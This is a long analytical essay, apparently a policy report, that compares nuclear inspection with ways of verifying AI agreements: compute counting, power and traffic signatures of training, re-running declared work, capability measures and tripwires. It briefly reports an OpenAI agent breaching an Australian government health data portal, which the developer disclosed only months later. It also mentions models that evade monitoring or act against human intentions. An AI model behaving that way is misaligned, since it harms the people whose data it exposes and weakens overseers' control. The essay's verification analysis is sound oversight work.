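People who still regard chips as a chokepoint can reasonably reply that a single training run is a small part of what a leading AI project does. Ostrovsky reports that experiments take many times as much computing as the training run. If a project needed ten times as much for experiments, 100,000 H100s would take about 320 days to complete the whole program, compared with 29 days for the training run alone. With 10,000 chips, the program would take almost nine years, and the result would be obsolete long before then.

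Running many copies of a model also takes many chips. Each copy performs about two operations per weight for each token. If a model uses 100 billion of its weights at a time and each copy handles 100 tokens a second, one copy needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. An H100 working at 20 percent of its full speed could run ten copies, so a million copies would occupy 100,000 chips. A government that wanted AI to do the work of a large research institute or run cyber operations around the clock would need a site that is hard to hide, even if training the model had taken little computing.

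This is also why smuggling has not closed the gap between China and the United States. Even the upper estimate of 1.6 million H100-equivalents is less than a third of what Google alone owns. Kaplan, who attributes most recent progress to algorithms, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which require chips.

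The reply is convincing for a country that wants to overtake the leading developers, but weaker for one content to follow them. A follower can copy published methods and skip many of the failed experiments, or steal the finished weights and skip the training too. The reply also depends on the danger coming from large-scale use of AI. If a few copies of one model could help someone make a biological weapon, the relevant number of chips would be closer to 16 than to 100,000, and counting chips would offer little protection.

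## Civilian or military use: reactors, enrichment plants and data centers

An observer who has found a site and estimated its size still has to work out what it is for. At a nuclear site, inspectors can often narrow the possibilities by measuring the material. Computation leaves no material behind, so researchers have looked for clues in a data center's power use and data traffic.

### Enrichment beyond what reactors need

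Engineers design each reactor for fuel of a particular enrichment, so inspectors can compare what a state produces with what its declared reactors use. President Obama made a similar comparison between Fordow's capacity and the needs of a power reactor. Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only working power reactor, and a research reactor in Tehran uses uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. None of Iran's reactors ran on the 60 percent uranium that the country had accumulated by June 2025. Iran said it wanted such uranium to make medical isotopes, but making them takes only small amounts.

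Lower enrichment levels are harder to interpret, because enriching uranium for civilian use takes much of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238, and a plant removes most of it in the early steps. The last column of the table assumes the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste.

| Enrichment | Typical use | Uranium-238 for each kg of uranium-235 | Work toward 90 percent already done |
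|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Reactors that run on natural uranium | 140 kg | None |
| 3.5 percent | Most power reactors | 28 kg | Nearly three-quarters |
| 20 percent | Some research reactors | 4 kg | About nine-tenths |
| 60 percent | Very few civilian uses | 0.67 kg | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | Weapons, some submarines, older research reactors | 0.11 kg | All |

A large stock of ordinary reactor fuel means a state could build a bomb sooner, but measuring the fuel can't show whether the state intends to. Even weapons-grade uranium has other uses, such as fueling American and British submarines, and the IAEA's standard agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for that purpose.

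### Fuel that leaves the reactor early

The main clue to whether plutonium was made for weapons is how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 sometimes splits on its own and releases neutrons, which can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7 percent plutonium-240.

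Plutonium-240 forms only from plutonium-239 that is already in the fuel. During a short stay, the amount of plutonium-239 grows in proportion to exposure (the heat each tonne of fuel has released), and the amount of plutonium-240 grows with the square of exposure. Their ratio is therefore roughly:

plutonium-240 ÷ plutonium-239 ≈ constant × exposure

Doubling a fuel's short stay in the reactor roughly doubles the ratio. Fuel in a modern power reactor often releases around 50,000 megawatt-days per tonne over several years, while Albright's figure for the fuel North Korea unloaded in 1994 is 400 to 800. The simple formula no longer works at the higher figure, where about a quarter of the plutonium is plutonium-240.

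Satellite images may show a reactor shutting down more often than electricity production requires, although some designs can refuel without shutting down. Inspectors inside the plant can record when fuel goes in and comes out, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a plutonium sample.

Operators also remove fuel early for non-military reasons, such as leaking rods. The US Department of Energy has said that a state could build a bomb even with plutonium from ordinary power reactors, where fuel stays in longer, and the IAEA's 8 kg threshold applies to that plutonium too. India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, then called the test a peaceful explosion.

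### How training differs from other computing

Training an AI model repeats the same cycle of calculation and data exchange many thousands of times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts a typical cycle at about one second. Power use falls by around 30 percent while the chips exchange data. Because thousands of chips pause together, the whole site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites swings of tens of megawatts when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model.

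Chips running inference do not all reach peak power at once, because users send requests at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which inference left about 21 percent of the power capacity free. Training left only about 3 percent free because its chips all peaked together.

The traffic between chips differs even more. If the chips training a trillion-weight model exchange 2 terabytes of changes every 10 seconds, each group holding one copy of the model sends about 200 gigabytes a second. Now suppose that a group of 128 chips runs the finished model for users and each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a chatbot service sends about 200 bytes of packaging with each token:

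128 × 1,000 × 200 bytes ≈ 26 megabytes a second

In this example, training needs nearly 8,000 times as much traffic. The gap narrows as developers learn to train with less frequent exchanges.

| Work | Power use | Traffic between groups of chips | Data entering and leaving the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pulses about once a second | Very heavy | Training data in, finished weights out |
| Inference for users | Irregular, follows demand | Light | A constant stream of requests and answers |
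| Cryptocurrency mining | Steady | Almost none | Very little |
| Scientific simulation | Varies, sometimes in regular cycles | Often heavy | Starting data in, results out |

Mining is the easiest of these to confirm, because anyone can quickly check the solutions that miners produce.

### Experiments with power measurements

Researchers have tested these clues mainly on single chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including measures of power, temperature and memory use, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The owner's software reads these counters, so a foreign inspector could trust the readings only if the chips had additional security.

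Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. Training stood out mainly during weight updates, when the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory and its power draw briefly dips.

Both teams gave a program labeled examples of training and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work the owner had declared and flagged anything that looked different. Inspectors would need temporary access to the owner's hardware to make these recordings, but they would not need examples of forbidden work.

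Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings for a whole data center. Their program divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, finds the strongest rhythms in each, and looks for one that persists from piece to piece. It allows the rhythm to drift, because a training step cannot end until the slowest chip finishes. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of training runs with no drift, but only 59 percent of those with slight drift.

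| What the researchers measured | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2 percent accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Current in the power cables | 930 five-second recordings from one chip, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs | 97 percent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
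| Departures from recordings of declared work | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip, with one small model | At least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches of training flagged, and one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Power use of a whole data center | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96 percent of training runs detected, with 1 percent false alarms |

These are good results for such new methods, but the test conditions were easier than those an inspector would face. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's program fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest kinds of disguised work when it had not seen them before. False alarms would also add up at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own probe and each probe produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour.

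A single meter for the whole site would be more manageable. With a 1 percent error rate, it would give about three false alarms a day from five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days by combining each day's evidence. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because a longer average blends the high and low parts of the cycle. A utility meter that records every 15 minutes would miss the pulses.

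The simulation still needs testing at a real data center. Its training pattern follows published measurements, but the researchers had to construct the inference pattern themselves.

### Why the type of work does not show its purpose

Even a perfect classifier would only separate training from other work. It could not show how a finished model is used, because the chips perform the same kind of calculation whether the model is answering customers' questions, helping officers plan an operation or writing code for the next model.

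Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects any regular schedule, whatever its cause. Servers that process large batches of documents may run on a cycle similar to that of training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider classification too coarse to check rules that forbid only certain kinds of development or use.

Training has also come to include much of the same work as ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Writing takes about two operations per weight for each token, and learning from the text takes about six. Suppose the chips reach 20 percent of their full speed when writing and 40 percent when learning, and the developer uses only one token in four for learning. The share of time spent writing would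 be:

(4 × 2 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (4 × 2 ÷ 0.2 + 6 ÷ 0.4) = 40 ÷ 55 ≈ 73 percent

The chips would spend nearly three-quarters of this training run generating text, as they do when serving customers. An agreement that limited training but allowed inference would have to state whether text generated during training counts as training or inference, and inspectors could not use a power meter to distinguish this work from serving customers.

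### Network taps

If the owner agrees, inspectors can examine the data itself using network taps, which copy data as it passes through a cable. Baker and colleagues find that taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but that manufacturers would have to modify some of their most advanced hardware to fit them. Connections between servers are easier to tap. Each carries around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so the taps would probably keep only random samples. In principle, the samples could show that a site ran the declared program and no other large one, but Baker and colleagues describe the necessary analysis as an unsolved problem.

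Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping only the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Their device would calculate a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive the hashes while the owner kept the data. They could later choose a period and ask the owner to send the data from that period to a secure facility for checking.

This would prove what entered and left the site and when, and the owner could not rewrite the records afterward. It would not directly show what the chips did in between. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

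### Re-running declared work

Inspectors could check what happened in between by repeating some of the work. The owner would save the inputs, outputs and model weights, and inspectors would re-run a random sample on computers they trusted. A match would support the owner's claim that a particular model produced a particular output. If the owner had misreported one record in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one false record in 3,200 checks would be:

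1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96 percent

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do enough checks at a site of any size.

An honest re-run may differ slightly from the original because computers round their results. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds down after each addition. If it adds the two 0.4s together first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hawkeye* that such differences can build up over a long computation.

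For inference, researchers have largely solved this problem. *DiFR* (2025) reports that over 98 percent of tokens match exactly when someone re-runs a model's answers, so a large number of mismatches would be suspicious. Cankaya obtained exact matches on Nvidia chips by fixing the chip model, the weights, the software, the division of work among chips and the number of requests processed together, except in a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An inspector would not need the same chips, because Cankaya's software reproduced the results of four Nvidia chip models on ordinary processors. The full test used a small language model.

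Training is harder to repeat, and Cankaya did not test it. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimized for speed. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating random segments between saved copies of the weights and accepting approximate matches. They also suggest that the owner put the training data in a verifiably random order, but this does not work when the model generates its own data during training, as in reinforcement learning. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop.

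Re-running can confirm declared work but cannot show that the owner declared everything. Inspectors would also have to compare the declared chip time with the total available, using chip counts and power measurements. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could not account for 5 percent of them, the missing time would allow about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training at 40 percent of full speed, five times the lowest ceiling in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

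### Samples and records

A nuclear sample can settle how a site or material was used even when the owner's account is false, as dust from the Kalaye Electric workshop in Iran did. Plutonium also carries a record of its time in a reactor. Inspectors can make such measurements years later and use them to rule out some of a government's explanations, though the measurements do not reveal its intentions.

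A chip keeps no lasting trace of its past calculations. Each new program overwrites the memory, and the same hardware can switch from serving customers to training a model without any visible change. An inspector who arrives after the work is finished has to rely on the owner's records, so meters and network taps have to be in place before the work begins.

Checking AI work also requires more intrusive access than checking nuclear material. A laboratory can measure a uranium particle without learning how the centrifuge works, whereas re-running AI work means handling a developer's model weights and perhaps its customers' private messages. Most proposals therefore rely on a secure data center that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that developing one would take one to six years.

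## Capability without a test explosion

Power meters and network taps might show that a data center had trained a model, but a rival government would mostly want to know what the model can do. Test explosions gave outsiders much of the equivalent information about nuclear weapons. They showed that a device worked, roughly how powerful it was and when it went off. Countries could not easily hide this, because debris and seismic waves cross borders. The Soviet Union kept its 1949 test secret, but President Truman announced it 25 days later. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model every day on its own machines without sending any signal beyond the building.

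### Bombs that nobody exploded

States did not need a test explosion to be able to build a bomb, and those that tested usually did so late in their programs. China had been producing weapons-grade uranium for nine months when it exploded its first device in October 1964. Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb by the late 1980s, but it tested only in May 1998, after India did.

South Africa never tested a bomb. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that one of its satellites had photographed an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American analysts confirmed the find, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments. South African officials later said that they had not yet had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb and had planned to rehearse the test without it.

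Outsiders detected South Africa preparing a nuclear test before it had a bomb. By 1989 it had six bombs but had not carried out a test that outsiders could detect. The bombs used a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The United States had trusted the same principle enough to use it at Hiroshima without a test.

Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons or testing one, although many analysts attribute the double flash of 1979 to an Israeli test. American experts who visited Israel's Dimona nuclear center in the 1960s did not find the underground reprocessing plant. But US intelligence analysts concluded in 1974 that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, based on its uranium purchases, its work on enrichment and its investment in an expensive missile suited to nuclear warheads. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave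 a British newspaper photographs from inside the center.

Governments could judge these untested programs partly by their fissile material. The lack of a test is a bigger problem for people monitoring AI, because computing capacity is a much weaker guide to what a model can do.

### How outsiders find out

Most people learn what a model can do when its developer releases it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). DeepSeek chose the release date, and anyone could test R1 from that day.

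Developers also keep some models internal, though OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to include one in a published chart. OpenAI published a chart of its models' progress in November 2026, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic's chart, published two weeks later, also includes an unreleased system.

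A published result can reveal more about such a model. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The model constructed a space that can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a separate build report records that the proof-checking program Lean accepted the central theorem.

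Outsiders can therefore check the mathematics without relying on OpenAI. They still depend on the company to learn how much computing the model used, how often it failed and how much help people gave it. Chemists could date the Soviet explosion of 1949 from its debris, but a proof does not show when a model first became able to write it. A rival government knows only that OpenAI had this ability by 4 December.

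Outside evaluators can get more access, but on the developer's terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

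METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. This surprised even professional AI forecasters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports their forecasts of when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The most bullish forecaster had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. Within a week of the METR report, all of them expected it in 2027. Anthropic's staff could observe the acceleration as it happened, but these forecasters had to wait for a redacted summary.

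An incident is the most likely way for outsiders to learn something before the developer decides to share it, because the victim may find evidence in its own records. But in Australia, the government had to rely on OpenAI to notice a breach and decide when to report it. In November 2026, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent had breached a government data portal for public health insurance in June. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

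### Whether rivals can follow each other's progress

These cases are relevant to a dispute about the sabotage threats that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. These threats can deter only if rivals recognize a dangerous project in time.

Arnold doubts that states can tell how far a rival's AI project has advanced. They can watch chips, computing capacity and data centers, but better algorithms, model designs and use of data may matter just as much, as DeepSeek's release suggested. Progress may also come in bursts, leaving little time between a breakthrough and its use. The work is spread over many sites and companies, including at least a dozen companies in the United States. Closer observation would require espionage, which could raise tensions and help the spying state advance its own program.

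He concludes that states could err in two ways. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to respond while China took a decisive lead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting advanced AI development, had raised a related objection that April in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI argues that successful deterrence needs a red line that a rival must cross to do the forbidden thing and that others can monitor. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks that would be too late, because such research might improve AI faster than a rival could identify it and respond. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

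Moving the line to a lower level of ability creates other problems. A model trained to write better software probably becomes better at AI research too, so a rule against one affects the other. Developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance.

MIRI also finds the proposal's argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot make that threat credible unless it can tell whether a rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to find out. MIRI would instead draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

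Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They argue that rules about escalation and transparency should help, because rivals who cannot see each other's progress may strike early or by mistake. They still propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. They say most projections allow months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

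They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that the US might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. A state could begin with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks or small acts of sabotage. It could then use the pressure to obtain inspections, which would make more precise limits possible.

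This is a fair answer to the claim that a vague threat cannot deter, but it does not show how a state would recognize that a rival had crossed the line. Automated research happens inside a company, so it is not obvious to everyone the way a power grid failure is. In their reply to Arnold, they largely grant his point about visibility and dispute only whether it counts against their proposal.

The Anthropic investigation supports MIRI's point about gradual change. Research at Anthropic was already moving about twice as fast, but the company had not obviously crossed the line Hendrycks and Khoja draw between AI-assisted and fully autonomous research, and no single event need mark that crossing. But outsiders learned about the acceleration while people were still involved in the research, which fits the view that there may be time to notice.

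Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviews both sides and attempts a rough forecast of whether Chinese sabotage or threats would slow American development by at least six months. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

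0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

The figures are personal judgments, but they show how doubts about recognizing a threat weaken deterrence even before anyone considers a response.

### Measuring ability in human time

A red line based on ability needs a measure of ability. METR's is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models try the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The following is a simplified version of the curve that links task length to success:

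chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ time horizon)

On this curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours and on 80 percent of those that take about 7 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

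*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

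The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Success on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure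 and 41 times Google's. The estimates are extrapolations from other test scores, which may explain some of the gap.

A foreign government could measure time horizons without a developer's help, because METR's update covers public models. The government would need access to the service and a set of tasks that people had already timed. But it could begin only after a model was released, and the developer might have a stronger one for internal use only.

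### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Companies would agree on limits based partly on this measure and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

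Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", which implies that even well-informed rivals could not easily have worked them out.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but raised three objections, including that the measure covers only pretraining, so it ignores what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives scores from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models. The loss in the table is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.

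| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An observer who relied on loss alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

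Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat at almost no cost by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use a pause to develop better training methods.

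The figures are also hard to compare across companies. Faisal explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Kaplan would therefore track several other things alongside loss. The next table shows what an outsider would need in order to measure each one.

| Measure | What an outsider needs | Possible without the developer's help? |
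|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Use of the model and a set of timed tasks | Yes, after release |
| Pretraining loss | The model as it was before reinforcement learning | No, unless the developer has published those weights |
| Overall ability after training | Use of the finished model | Yes, after release |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Use of the model and a realistic monitoring system | Partly, after release |
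| How much AI speeds up AI research | The developer's internal records | No |

The speedup of AI research is the measure closest to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, and it is among the hardest for outsiders to obtain.

### Looking for a tripwire

A tripwire is an event that states or companies agree in advance will trigger a response, such as a pause or an inspection. A nuclear test was a poor tripwire because the state already had a working device by the time anyone detected it. By the time an AI model is released, its developer likewise already has the capability, so a useful tripwire would have to come earlier.

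The best candidate so far is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when AI capabilities progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

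This is the strongest case for a tripwire. The threshold concerns the speed of AI research, which is a more direct sign of the danger than the size of a building. A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal penalties, and METR had already examined the evidence inside the company. The public learned of the warning while people still directed the research. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the timing, governments would have had months or years to respond.

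The case against it comes from the same events. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that the company said it might soon meet. METR's estimate was too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold, a range with the twofold threshold in the middle. A foreign government would have far less information than METR, which had unusual access, and a secret state project would not file reports with a securities regulator.

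Cooperative developers could still use such a threshold, especially if outside evaluators checked it and governments required prompt reporting. But it would not protect a state against a rival determined to hide its progress. Without the developer's consent, outsiders can observe only physical events, such as chip production and data center construction, and MIRI wants to base the threshold on these. They show how much computing a rival could do, but better algorithms may let it train a dangerous model at a smaller site.

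## Nuclear inspection methods in proposals for AI agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI could learn more about each other's projects than outsiders can observe, by requiring declarations, sending inspectors and installing instruments inside data centers. Most proposals for such agreements borrow from nuclear inspection, which has caught some violations and missed others.

### The record of nuclear inspection

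In 2023 Baker reviewed three families of nuclear agreements. In each family, the strongest widely used monitoring system had no known major failure, but weaker systems missed violations or left doubts.

| Aim of the agreements | Strongest system | What it has detected | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the spread of weapons | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Iran's undeclared nuclear work | Basic safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
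| Limiting US and Russian arsenals | On-site inspections and satellites | A Russian missile that, according to the US, broke a 1987 treaty | Satellites alone left several accusations unsettled |
| Banning nuclear tests | The International Monitoring System | All six North Korean tests | Earlier sensors left the 1979 double flash unexplained |

These are short records. Suppose a system has caught every violation so far. It could still be unreliable, because a poor system can succeed a few times by luck. The highest miss rate that would leave at least a 5 percent chance of a perfect record is:

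highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of violations)

The answer is 95 percent for a single violation and 39 percent for six. The six North Korean tests were also easier to detect than most violations, because North Korea announced them. The Additional Protocol has been tried even less. Baker knew of no state that had built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while following it, and of only one likely weapons program, Iran's.

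Baker also found that no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under basic safeguards. Iraq came close in 1990, when it planned to build a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel.

Basic safeguards missed secret sites largely because their negotiators had not designed them to find any. Baker lists four explanations that experts give: the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report such sites, thought most states could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel, believed governments would never accept wide-ranging inspections, and knew of no good method for the IAEA to use. Iraq proved them wrong about the intelligence agencies, and their other beliefs became outdated. By then the gap was hard to close, because each state had to ratify the Additional Protocol separately. Changes that needed only a majority vote, such as new inspection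 equipment, came years sooner.

### Baker's case for optimism, three years later

Baker applied the history of nuclear inspections to agreements on AI training that needs thousands of specialized chips. He was optimistic, provided that engineers first developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

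Baker found nuclear precedents for handling concerns about secrecy, cost and legal authority. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Under earlier treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other station 30 monitors outside missile factories to check what left the gates. Baker roughly calculated that inspecting large AI data centers would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA had about $150 million in 2022. On legal authority, he noted that the IAEA started with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's declared nuclear facilities.

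Later events have weakened some of Baker's assumptions. He wanted to adapt nuclear accounting to chips, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so any accounts would now start with a large gap. He also limited his argument to training that needs very large numbers of chips. He recognized that better algorithms could reduce the number needed, and they have since done so quickly.

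Nuclear verification systems have also had setbacks. Russia opposed further inspections under New START before the treaty expired, and inspectors have lost track of Iran's most enriched uranium. The test ban's clean record is in dispute because the United States has accused China of a secret test.

None of this proves that a strong inspection system missed a major violation, and Baker's answer to whether inspectors can detect cheating mostly stands. But the systems depend on states continuing to admit inspectors, and that condition was no longer met in Iran and Russia, even though the technology still worked.

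### Three streams of information

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the IAEA compares about once a year for each state: what the state reports; what the agency collects itself, mostly through inspections; and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

One example of the comparison is Syria's purchase of barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding. According to Baker, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large amounts of it between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the building at Al Kibar. Together, these facts made Syria's explanation hard to believe, though none would prove much alone.

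Declarations are useful even when they are false. A state that reports only its total number of missiles is hard to catch in a lie. If it has to report the number at each base, inspectors can disprove the declaration by finding a different number at one base.

Krawec assessed 24 IAEA tools for use with AI and discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
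| A database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state's agreements require | Company reports on incidents, outside audits and attempts to break a model's safeguards | Medium, because companies would have to agree |
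| An itemized list of the nuclear material at each facility | A confidential list of the chips, memory and other hardware at each data center | Low, because no body has the power to demand one |

The two easier tools would supply public information and statements from developers, but no measurements made by inspectors. Without such measurements, the comparison loses much of its value. A database built largely from company announcements would often repeat what a developer had already reported, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the report was accurate.

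Independent measurements would make the lists much more useful. Suppose a company declared 60,000 H100-equivalents at a site, which would draw about 60 MW. If a trusted meter showed the site drawing 100 MW, inspectors could ask what the rest was for.

### Three designs from 2025

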